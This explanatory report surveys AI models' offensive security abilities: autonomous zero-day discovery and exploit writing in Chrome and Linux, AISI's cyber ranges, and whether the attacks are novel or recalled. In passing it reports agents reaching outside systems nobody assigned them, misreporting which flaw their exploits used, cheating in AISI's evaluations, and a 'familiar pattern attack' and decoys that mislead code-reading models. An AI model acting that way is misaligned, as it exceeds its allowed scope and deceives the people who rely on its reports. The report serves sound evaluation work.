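| Android | Copy photos and other personal data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone |
| Windows | Crash a server again and again | The server accepts a recent type of web connection |
| Linux | Run any command with full control of a server | The server uses a particular networking feature |

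The researchers gave the model an initial prompt, and it found the flaws and wrote the exploits itself, according to ITHome's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, reports that the Chrome work led to 62 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including 13 for sandbox escapes. Google patched all the vulnerabilities by Chrome 156.

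The software makers' records support much of Anthropic's account. In its release notes, Google credits Anthropic's researchers and Claude with some of the fixes, as Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports, and Apple credits them for the central Safari flaw. The Android case is less certain. Anthropic describes it as fixed, but reporters at The Hacker News could not find the fix in public records. Mynavi News also notes that the public entry for the Windows flaw names a different component than Anthropic does.

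A patch confirms that a flaw existed, but not that the whole chain worked as described. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests with the same model while it is unreleased. Five successes also don't show how often the model fails on targets like these.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Several earlier searches had found serious flaws in Linux. Carlini used Anthropic's coding agent to find one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. The company behind a tool called Xint Code used a language model to search the kernel for about an hour and found a flaw that affects many versions of Linux, according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*.

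OpenAI's search in mid-October 2026 was far larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes how the company's agents worked through the kernel in stages, using a model OpenAI had not yet released. The agents sought local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it.

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. A first group of agents selected the security-relevant parts that an ordinary user can reach. This left 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. A second group read them and identified 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours.

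Other agents then tried to trigger each candidate inside an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 (74.7%) in 30 hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of the 584 failures came from a mistake in the model's analysis.

Next, agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with the normal protections of a common version of Linux. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave full control, some with techniques that outside experts did not recognise, and another 291 proofs of concept that leaked information. Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them into 948 distinct vulnerabilities, 41% of the original candidates. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw, and security researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before sending anything to the maintainers. Some of the 948 were already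 known when the analysis ended after ten days, because maintainers had patched 61 of them.

An earlier run had shown why human review was necessary. The agents claimed 200 successful exploits, each for a flaw that OpenAI had assigned to them, but reviewers found that 20 of these had gained full control through a different zero-day. An automatic check that looks only at whether the agent gained full control would pass all 200, even though those 20 were no evidence that the assigned flaw leads to full control.

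A maintainer who trusted the mistaken report would repair the assigned flaw and leave open the one the exploit really used. OpenAI tightened its rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. One way to check is to repair that flaw and run the exploit again. If the exploit still works, the explanation is wrong.

The October run cost $1,213,430 in computing charges. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* compares this with a July run by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tried the October system on a specially hardened kernel that Google uses for a competition. The table compares these runs with Anthropic's and includes averages calculated from the totals.

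| Search | Computing cost | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on known Firefox flaws | about $4,000 | 2 exploits, without the sandbox | about $2,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen findings | a few hundred dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux | $513,690 | 166 exploits | $3,095 |
| October system on Linux | $1,213,430 | 948 exploited flaws | $1,280 |
| October system on the hardened kernel | $32,936 | 21 exploits | $1,568 |

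The rows are only roughly comparable, because a finding in OpenBSD is different from a working exploit for Linux. The average cost fell by more than half in the roughly three months between the two ordinary Linux runs, though workflow improvements may account for part of that. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. OpenAI's averages are much lower, but they exclude the cost of the researchers who built the system and reviewed its output.

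### How much the agents can do alone

Lbath and colleagues compare claims like these by rating each on two scales. The autonomy scale follows the levels of driving automation, with each level based on how much of the task a person still has to do. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. The table lists the levels and the dates when systems first reached them in discovering vulnerabilities.

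| Level | The system's part in the task | First shown in discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Contributes nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a person who does everything | – |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a person specifies | by early 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but needs a person to prepare each target or to help when it gets stuck | 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
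| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

The second scale measures correctness, which Lbath and colleagues define as precision judged by whoever receives the results. At C0, most results are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most are right. C2 requires an expert's precision, or about 90% where nobody has published an expert's rate. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

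XBOW's 72% in June 2025 was the first result at A4 and C1. That August, an agent for Android apps reached A4 and C2, and 97% of the zero-days it reported were confirmed. Mythos Preview added C3 in May 2026.

Lbath and colleagues rate discovery separately from validation, which means confirming or rejecting candidates and proving the real ones. By November 2026, agents had reached A4 and C2 in both tasks, whether the system was private to a laboratory, open to selected partners, on public sale or built on an open-weight model. Only a system for selected partners had reached C3. The evidence for the open-weight group is a search of a production codebase with DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which 94.5% of reports proved true.

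A5 has weaker support in practice. The evidence comes from incidents in which agents under evaluation turned to outside systems that nobody had assigned to them, and correctness in those incidents was only C1.

These ratings record the best that any system has managed on some set of targets. A typical agent on a typical program may do much worse. AI agents also did most of the scoring, from a collection of more than 53,000 sources. When two of the researchers first rated 16 of the results, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only ten. After the researchers wrote clearer rules and the agents scored everything again, they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16. Stricter evidence standards change the main result only slightly. If Lbath and colleagues leave out claims backed only by a developer's word, discovery at A4 begins in August 2025 instead of June.

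### What the counts leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models whose results they report, and they decide which searches to publish. The highest ratings for discovery have independent confirmation, but the costs and the numbers of attempts come mostly from the companies. Success rates also vary far more than the published searches suggest. For reports written with language models, Lbath and colleagues cite confirmation rates from about 5% at the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL.

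Details are scarce because publishing them would help attackers. In April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues described very few of them. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Practically no other document would produce the same hash. Once a flaw is fixed, they can release the document, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but readers can't judge its contents until it is released.

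Nobody knows how many flaws these searches missed. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities. An agent that makes 10 reports, 9 of them right, has a precision of 90% but finds only 9% of the flaws. An agent that makes 100 reports, 60 of them right, has a precision of 60% but finds far more flaws. The first agent would rate higher on the correctness scale. Lbath and colleagues still chose precision because people can check every report but can't count the flaws still hidden in real software.

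Tests on known flaws allow at least an estimate of how much a search misses. In Heelan's test, o3 missed the flaw in 92 of 100 runs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) ran a similar test on past logic bugs and also searched for new ones. Of the four ways of using a language model that it tested, the simplest worked best. However, a model may have read about an old flaw during training, in which case the test will make it look more thorough than it is.

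## Can a model break into a network with no planted way in?

Finding a flaw in one program is rarely enough to break into an organisation. Its network may contain thousands of machines, and an attacker who gets into one usually has to move through others to reach anything valuable. Researchers can't test this on a company without its consent, so they build cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising or testing attacks.

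### The planted-route problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has built several ranges. It described the earlier ones as networks in which experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security company that built them also sells custom scenarios for testing particular attack paths.

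When designers plant a way into a test range, a model that succeeds may only have found what they left for it. The model also never faces a range with no way through, as it might with a real network. Designers probably tend to plant weaknesses they already know about, so recalling standard techniques may be enough to succeed.

When testers plant flaws, they can count how many are missed. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A network with no planted route may have no route in at all, so a model's failure to break in proves little. If the model succeeds, that is much better evidence that it can discover a route by itself than success through a planted one.

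### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges with a planted route, is a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, also in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

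A small improvement on each step can make a model much more likely to finish a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and success on one did not affect the next, a model that got past each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 3 runs in 10, and one that did so 98.4% of the time would finish about 6 in 10. The newer version's lead may also be partly due to luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one could still lead by three or more runs out of ten up to about 13% of the time.

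These results were good evidence that models could carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that they could discover one, because the route had been planted. The Last Ones also had no active defenders or defensive tools.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range to date, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

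AISI spent five months building and securing the range with SpecterOps's help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the protections. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, which are independent systems for managing Windows accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software that monitors for attacks.

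Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering the hash that Windows stores in place of the administrator's password. Each run began on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. AISI disabled internet access throughout.

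The hash confirms that a model reached the goal, since a model has practically no chance of guessing it, but it doesn't show how the model got there. Some of OpenAI's Linux exploits passed as proof of the wrong flaw because of the same gap. The gap matters because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any claim about original research therefore needs evidence of how the models worked as well as the hash.

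### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of doing that, though GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail in some future runs.

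Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failures are still informative because the other models' results proved that a route existed. Skill at writing exploits was apparently not enough here, since GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 working Linux exploits in July, though in a workflow designed for that purpose.

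Every GPT-6.2 Astra run solved the range, so someone paying for a single run could expect to spend about the median of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost a similar amount, but it was a rare success among many failures.

Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares attacking a network with building one, so it doesn't show how well human attackers would do.

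### What the models did

AISI observed both Astra models doing “original and experimental security research”, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. They used knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

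That may be partly because the earlier ranges gave models less reason to do research. A model that recognises each weakness in a planted chain can reach the end without inventing anything. But GPT-5.6 Sol also needed to do research to get through Zero Energy and failed, so the newer models' greater ability must explain at least part of the change.

"Original" techniques are not necessarily new to the field, since some specialists may already use them. The models are very unlikely to have memorised a solution to Zero Energy, because AISI had never used the range before, but they may have recalled individual techniques from training.

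### Caveats about the research claim

The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login details, but they began from what AISI called “a position of assumed compromise”, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

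Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence that a model can get into a hardened network from outside. It is better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold, because the models still had to work out how to get from there to the administrator's hash with no planted route. It is hard to judge how much of the intended difficulty the error removed. Even without the error, AISI could not measure how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

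The error was also an unplanted weakness that AISI's own review missed. To exploit it, the models had to make their connections appear to come from inside the network. Real networks contain mistakes like this too. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to use separate tests in its next version for breaking in and for what a model does once it has a foothold.

Two other settings weaken the claim somewhat. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. These included Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. The models were trying to obtain a login secret, so this may have given them easier routes. The machines also lacked any patches issued since September 2026, so some of their flaws may already have been public, and using a known flaw takes less originality than finding a new one. However, the models had no internet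 access, so they could not look up anything published after their training.

### Caveats about real companies

The remaining caveats hardly affect the claim about research, but they limit what the results imply for real companies. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since refusals would hide it, but the results do not apply to somebody using the public version. AISI does think its results support OpenAI's "Critical" risk rating for the Astra models. A model can reach that threshold by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

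Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system monitored the network and responded to attacks. An attacker who works by trial and error benefits greatly from being able to fail unnoticed. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of detecting an intruder and shutting it out. The fastest run, at 5.3 hours, would escape detection about 57% of the time, a 15.4-hour run about 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour run only about 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, but it illustrates how much a faster model could gain on a monitored network.

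Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI reports that he thinks such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. It had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and no real users to deceive. It also lacked the outdated systems that accumulate in real companies and often make an attack easier. Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many real networks. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

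AISI calls its results “a floor, not a ceiling”, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. That is reasonable for the models' ability on this range. The results may not be a floor for a defended network, though, because the test had no security team, and a model could be far better at finding routes than the test showed and still get caught.

### FrontierCyber: tests on real products

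Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills, avoids the planted-route problem by using targets it did not build. Its FrontierCyber suite sets challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has an objective that Irregular can check, but no planted vulnerability or prescribed route. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two of the models that AISI later tested on Zero Energy.

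| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Irregular assigned the levels based on how difficult it expected each challenge to be. Its predictions may be a poor guide to what models find difficult, although chance may explain some of the pattern.

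Some challenges require only the use of a known vulnerability in a realistic setting, so solving one does not always mean discovering something new. But GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. On one up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change them. It examined the relevant parts of the phone's software and tested the idea on its own databases before altering the target message. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for fixing them and has withheld the technical details.

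Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A few months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because targets called "hardened" vary widely in how well they are protected. An attacker on a network has many machines to try and needs only one workable route, while a FrontierCyber challenge may require attacking one well-protected product. The setup error and the missing Windows protections also made Zero Energy less secure than its designers intended. Irregular's conclusion applies only to the model it tested, and the unreleased Claude model described earlier escaped Chrome's sandbox.

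Irregular's other tests are also relevant to whether a model could succeed against a network with a security team. On attacks with many stages, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On shorter tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, the rate rose from 85% to 100%. But it rose only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks, which test the ability to avoid detection. Zero Energy did not test this ability.

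## Are the attacks new, or recalled from training?

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including source code, patches, vulnerability reports and write-ups of past attacks. When a model breaks into a system, it may have worked out the attack or recalled it from training.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in it. He writes that AI tools find new instances of well-established kinds of error, and that he has not seen any AI report a new kind of flaw.

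Others think that models can find failures that nobody has described by reasoning about how a system works. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 can do this by understanding a piece of logic well enough to identify which input would break it, and that it also looks for bugs similar to ones fixed before and for patterns that tend to cause problems. Tech Newsday's *Claude 4.6 exposes 500+ high-severity security flaws in open-source code* quotes the statement.

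These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Stenberg's complaint is mainly about the kinds of flaws the models find, while the claim about reasoning is about their method. A model can find a buffer overflow that no one has noticed by reasoning about the code, even though buffer overflows are an old kind of flaw.

### What a model can have memorised

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included its answers or material that reveals them. A high score may then reflect memory as well as skill. Tests built on published vulnerabilities are especially prone to this, because a serious flaw usually has a patch and a catalogue entry, and sometimes a detailed walkthrough of the attack. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

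OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clearer example. In one test, GPT-6 Astra received the description and patch for a flaw catalogued in 2023 but failed to build a working exploit for it. The model then passed the test by recalling a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and using it to take control of the program.

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had written about. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat finding a zero-day as proof that the model didn't just recall the flaw, which is partly why they moved their testing from old flaws to unknown ones. The argument holds as long as the flaw was unknown. If a developer had mentioned it in an obscure forum, or fixed the same mistake in a related program, the training data might contain a strong hint.

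The argument also applies only to the individual flaw, and a model may have been trained on thousands of reports about the same kind of mistake. According to daily.dev, Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Xint Code found, belongs to the same class as Dirty Pipe, a well-known flaw from 2022. No model could have memorised Copy Fail before its discovery, but reports about Dirty Pipe in its training data would have been a good guide to what to look for.

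### The two versions of ExploitBench

ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, but no example of an input that triggers it. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw. It gets full marks if any attempt reaches the final stage, and otherwise gets credit for the stages it reached.

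GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The new version contains 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these flaws, according to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The new test is harder than the original, so the 61-point gap shouldn't all be attributed to memory. The original runs V8 outside a full browser, while the new version also includes official releases of Chrome. Some of the new flaws may not let an attacker run code under the test's conditions, in which case no model could score 100%.

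The scoring also seems to differ. The original test counts the best of five attempts, while the new score is probably an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of the 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, its best-of-five score would still be 39%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, so scoring could explain very little of the gap or most of it.

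Results from OpenAI's other tests help to separate memory from difficulty.

| Test | Could the model have read about the flaws? | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Probably, for most | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | No | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | No, with one exception | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| SRE-Bench | No, the programs are private | 88.0% | 55.9% |

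ExploitGym's 869 challenges use known flaws, and each comes with an input that triggers the flaw. Astra still failed most of them. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, and a judge rejects any exploit that uses a flaw other than the assigned one. A model that has probably read about many of the flaws may therefore still score only about 40%, so Astra's 39.0% on the new ExploitBench is not in itself a sign that it depends on memory.

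Astra also did well on two tests where recall could hardly have helped. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of its flaws are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. SRE-Bench requires a model to work out, without source code, how compiled programs function. OpenAI describes it as contamination-free because its makers wrote the programs privately. Astra's result on SRE-Bench is good evidence that it can understand unfamiliar software, though the test doesn't require an attack.

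The comparison between the two models also suggests that Astra wasn't recalling its attacks from training. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original ExploitBench and about 7 times as high on the new one. The second ratio falls to 3.4 if we use the 11.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored when it ran into fewer limits on the length of its attempts. Neither model could have memorised flaws disclosed that summer, so recall can't explain Astra's lead on the new benchmark. Astra also found and exploited two further, previously unknown flaws during the test.

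Both memory and difficulty probably contribute to the gap. Memory helped Astra at least once on the old test, when it used a flaw it recalled, and the new test is harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The published scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. That would require giving the same model old and new flaws of similar difficulty and scoring both sets the same way.

### Relatives of old flaws

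The clearest evidence that models use patterns comes from watching them search. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.6 looked for flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and then read the code, but neither turned up anything significant. It then read the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code, and came across an earlier security fix. It looked for other places that called the same function and might still have the problem, found one, and built a file that crashed Ghostscript.

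The model found the Ghostscript flaw using a clue in the project's own records, so it did not need to remember anything about Ghostscript from training. But the flaw was closely related to one the developers had already understood and fixed elsewhere. Researchers call searching for such related flaws variant analysis.

A flaw in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, had a similar origin. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 searched for calls to standard text-handling functions, some of which programmers have long known are easy to misuse, and found a buffer overflow. OpenAI describes a system that automates this approach. It takes old entries from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, extracts the pattern behind each one and searches other programs for related flaws. The security company Trail of Bits found the models especially effective at this.

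Opus 4.6 also found an overflow in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, and this case is better evidence of reasoning. Finding it required understanding LZW, the compression method that GIF files use, and how it interacts with the file format, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Tests could run every line of the program and take every branch without exposing the flaw, because only a precise sequence of operations triggers it. Finding the FFmpeg flaw described earlier required similar reasoning about a counter that could grow too large. However, Anthropic picked CGIF as an example from more than 500 finds, and the others may have depended much more on familiar patterns.

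### When familiar code misleads a model

Knowing what code usually does can also make a model miss a flaw. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) describes a short function that checks whether a letter is a vowel but leaves lower-case "u" off its list. Models that read it still tend to conclude that it accepts "u", apparently because they recognise the type of function and skip the details.

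The researchers turned this weakness into what they call a familiar pattern attack. An attacker adds a well-known function containing a small error to a program and makes a later step depend on its result. The program still runs as before, but a model reading the code predicts different behavior.

To test the attack, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the output of 50 short Python programs. They also tested versions with extra code that left each program's behaviour unchanged.

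| Version of the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original | 89.1% |
| With a familiar function added | 86.3% |
| With a subtly altered familiar function added | 16.7% |

The middle row is the control. Adding an ordinary, familiar function barely affected the models, so the extra length and complexity can't explain the sharp drop in the last row. Warning the models about the attack didn't help, and accuracy remained at 16.7%. Translating the altered functions into three other programming languages made only a modest difference, with accuracy between 19.3% and 24.6%.

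In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the names in the added functions with random strings, which doesn't change what the code does. The models' accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.6% with the ordinary functions and rose from 11.7% to 18.9% with the altered ones. The models were therefore relying mainly on the structure of the code, and much less on familiar names such as "is_vowel".

The researchers selected alterations that fooled GPT-4o, so the 16.7% doesn't estimate how often models misread unusual code. When they searched for more such alterations, fewer than one attempt in five succeeded. The three models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger reasoning models available in 2025 caught most of the alterations, but one small change to a standard function for calculating powers still cut their accuracy from 100% to an average of 13%.

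The models in these tests could not run the code. An agent that tried the vowel function on "u" would see the mistake at once. But an agent has to suspect a function before it decides to test it, so it may never check for a flaw in code that looks completely standard.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* tested agents that could run programs. The researchers inserted decoys into 33 open-source projects without changing the projects' tested behaviour. Each decoy imitated a real published vulnerability, but no input could reach its dangerous step. With the same budget, agents using five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities than they did in the original code. They spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens on the decoys. In a further test, an agent warned that there might be decoys still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities than it did with the same warning and no decoys.

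These results fit the idea that agents are drawn to code resembling known flaws. They don't measure the effect of familiarity alone, because the researchers also designed the decoys to be very hard to rule out. Unfamiliar suspicious code that took as long to check might waste nearly as much effort.

### Ten techniques that experts did not recognise

An attack can also be new in how it exploits a flaw. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found new flaws and combined them in new ways, but had used well-understood exploitation techniques.

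OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel provides the best evidence that models have since gone further. In a sample of 166 exploits, its researchers counted ten techniques they believed were new, Help Net Security reports. They showed the techniques to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who did not recognise them. It is unclear how many of the 166 exploits used a new technique. OpenAI's July run also produced exactly 166 exploits, so the sample may come from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the stronger model behind the October results.

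OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons, which makes sense while many machines remain unpatched, but nobody else can check the claim without them. Experts might disagree about whether a small variation on a known method counts as a new technique. As with return-oriented programming, others may also have used the same methods without publishing them. Intelligence agencies and companies that sell exploits have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

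If kernel specialists had never come across the techniques, the public text that models learn from probably doesn't describe them plainly. A model could still have put them together from published fragments, as human researchers often do.

### How new the findings are

OpenAI's tests of Astra on real products also involved new combinations. The company's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built an attack that escaped the sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test build lacked some protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It had web access throughout, so it could have looked up techniques, though not the flaws themselves.

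The table places the main findings on the four degrees of novelty introduced at the start.

| Degree of novelty | Findings | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known kind of flaw | Ghostscript, OpenSC, CGIF, Copy Fail | Strong. The flaws are public |
| New combination of known steps | Mythos Preview's Linux attacks, Astra's browser attack | Fairly strong, but mostly from the models' developers |
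| New technique | Ten methods of exploiting the Linux kernel | Moderate. Outside experts saw them, but the details are secret |
| New kind of flaw | None | – |

Astra's exploits for the recent V8 flaws belong at least in the second row if they also used zero-days. The original research AISI observed in Zero Energy might belong in the second or third row, depending on whether specialists already knew the methods.

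None of these accounts describes a wholly new kind of flaw. Stenberg had not seen one by May 2026, although much stronger models have appeared since. Carlini and colleagues point out that most humans who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known classes, though they give no figures. By this standard, the models' record is much like that of an ordinary professional, but these accounts don't show whether the models could match the few researchers who have opened up a new field of attack.

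Even a large search could easily find no new kinds of vulnerability. If one vulnerability in 10,000 were of a new kind, a search that found 948, as OpenAI's October run did, would have about a 91% chance of finding no new kinds. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, and the true rate depends partly on how finely people divide flaws into kinds. For example, someone could call the FFmpeg flaw a new kind of collision between a counter and a marker, or another memory error.

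The way developers set up these searches also makes such a discovery less likely. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm, but the tools that confirm them detect only the kinds of error their makers anticipated. An agent that suspected an entirely different kind of flaw would have to invent both the attack and a convincing way to show that it worked.

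## How does the search compare with human attackers' intuition?

Most human hackers, like the models, look for kinds of flaws that others have already described. Any difference between the two may lie in how they search. Few researchers have compared them directly. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents, found that only 12% of the assessments it covered included a comparison with humans.

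The people in these studies are professionals, students and contest players who volunteered. Criminals and spies rarely do, so the evidence about human attackers comes from people who use similar skills legally.

### How people search a program

*Hackers vs. Testers*, a 2018 paper by Daniel Votipka and other researchers, draws on interviews with 25 white-hat hackers (who look for flaws legally) and software testers. The interviewees relied heavily on prior experience. Reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) was an important part of the work, but the interviews were too broad to show in detail how people do it.

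In a second study, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers, all with at least three years' experience. Eleven specialised in finding vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each participant chose a program they had recently examined and repeated their original steps while sharing their screen, and the interviewer asked about their decisions.

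The 16 people worked in much the same way. They began with an overview, usually by listing the text strings in the program and the system functions it calls. They then scanned the promising-looking parts for features they recognised. When this raised a specific question, they did focused experiments, and 13 of them ran the program under chosen conditions to see whether it behaved as they expected. They used the answers to form better questions and went back to scanning.

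The human participants read very little of the code closely, although their guessing and testing looks similar to an agent's. None of them read more than 50 lines one by one, whereas Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines at once. One participant noticed that a function in a card game counted from 0 to 51. He took this for a deck of cards, saw a variable called "hold", which is a poker term, and stopped reading because he knew enough. When nothing looked familiar, participants used crude rules, such as starting with the largest function.

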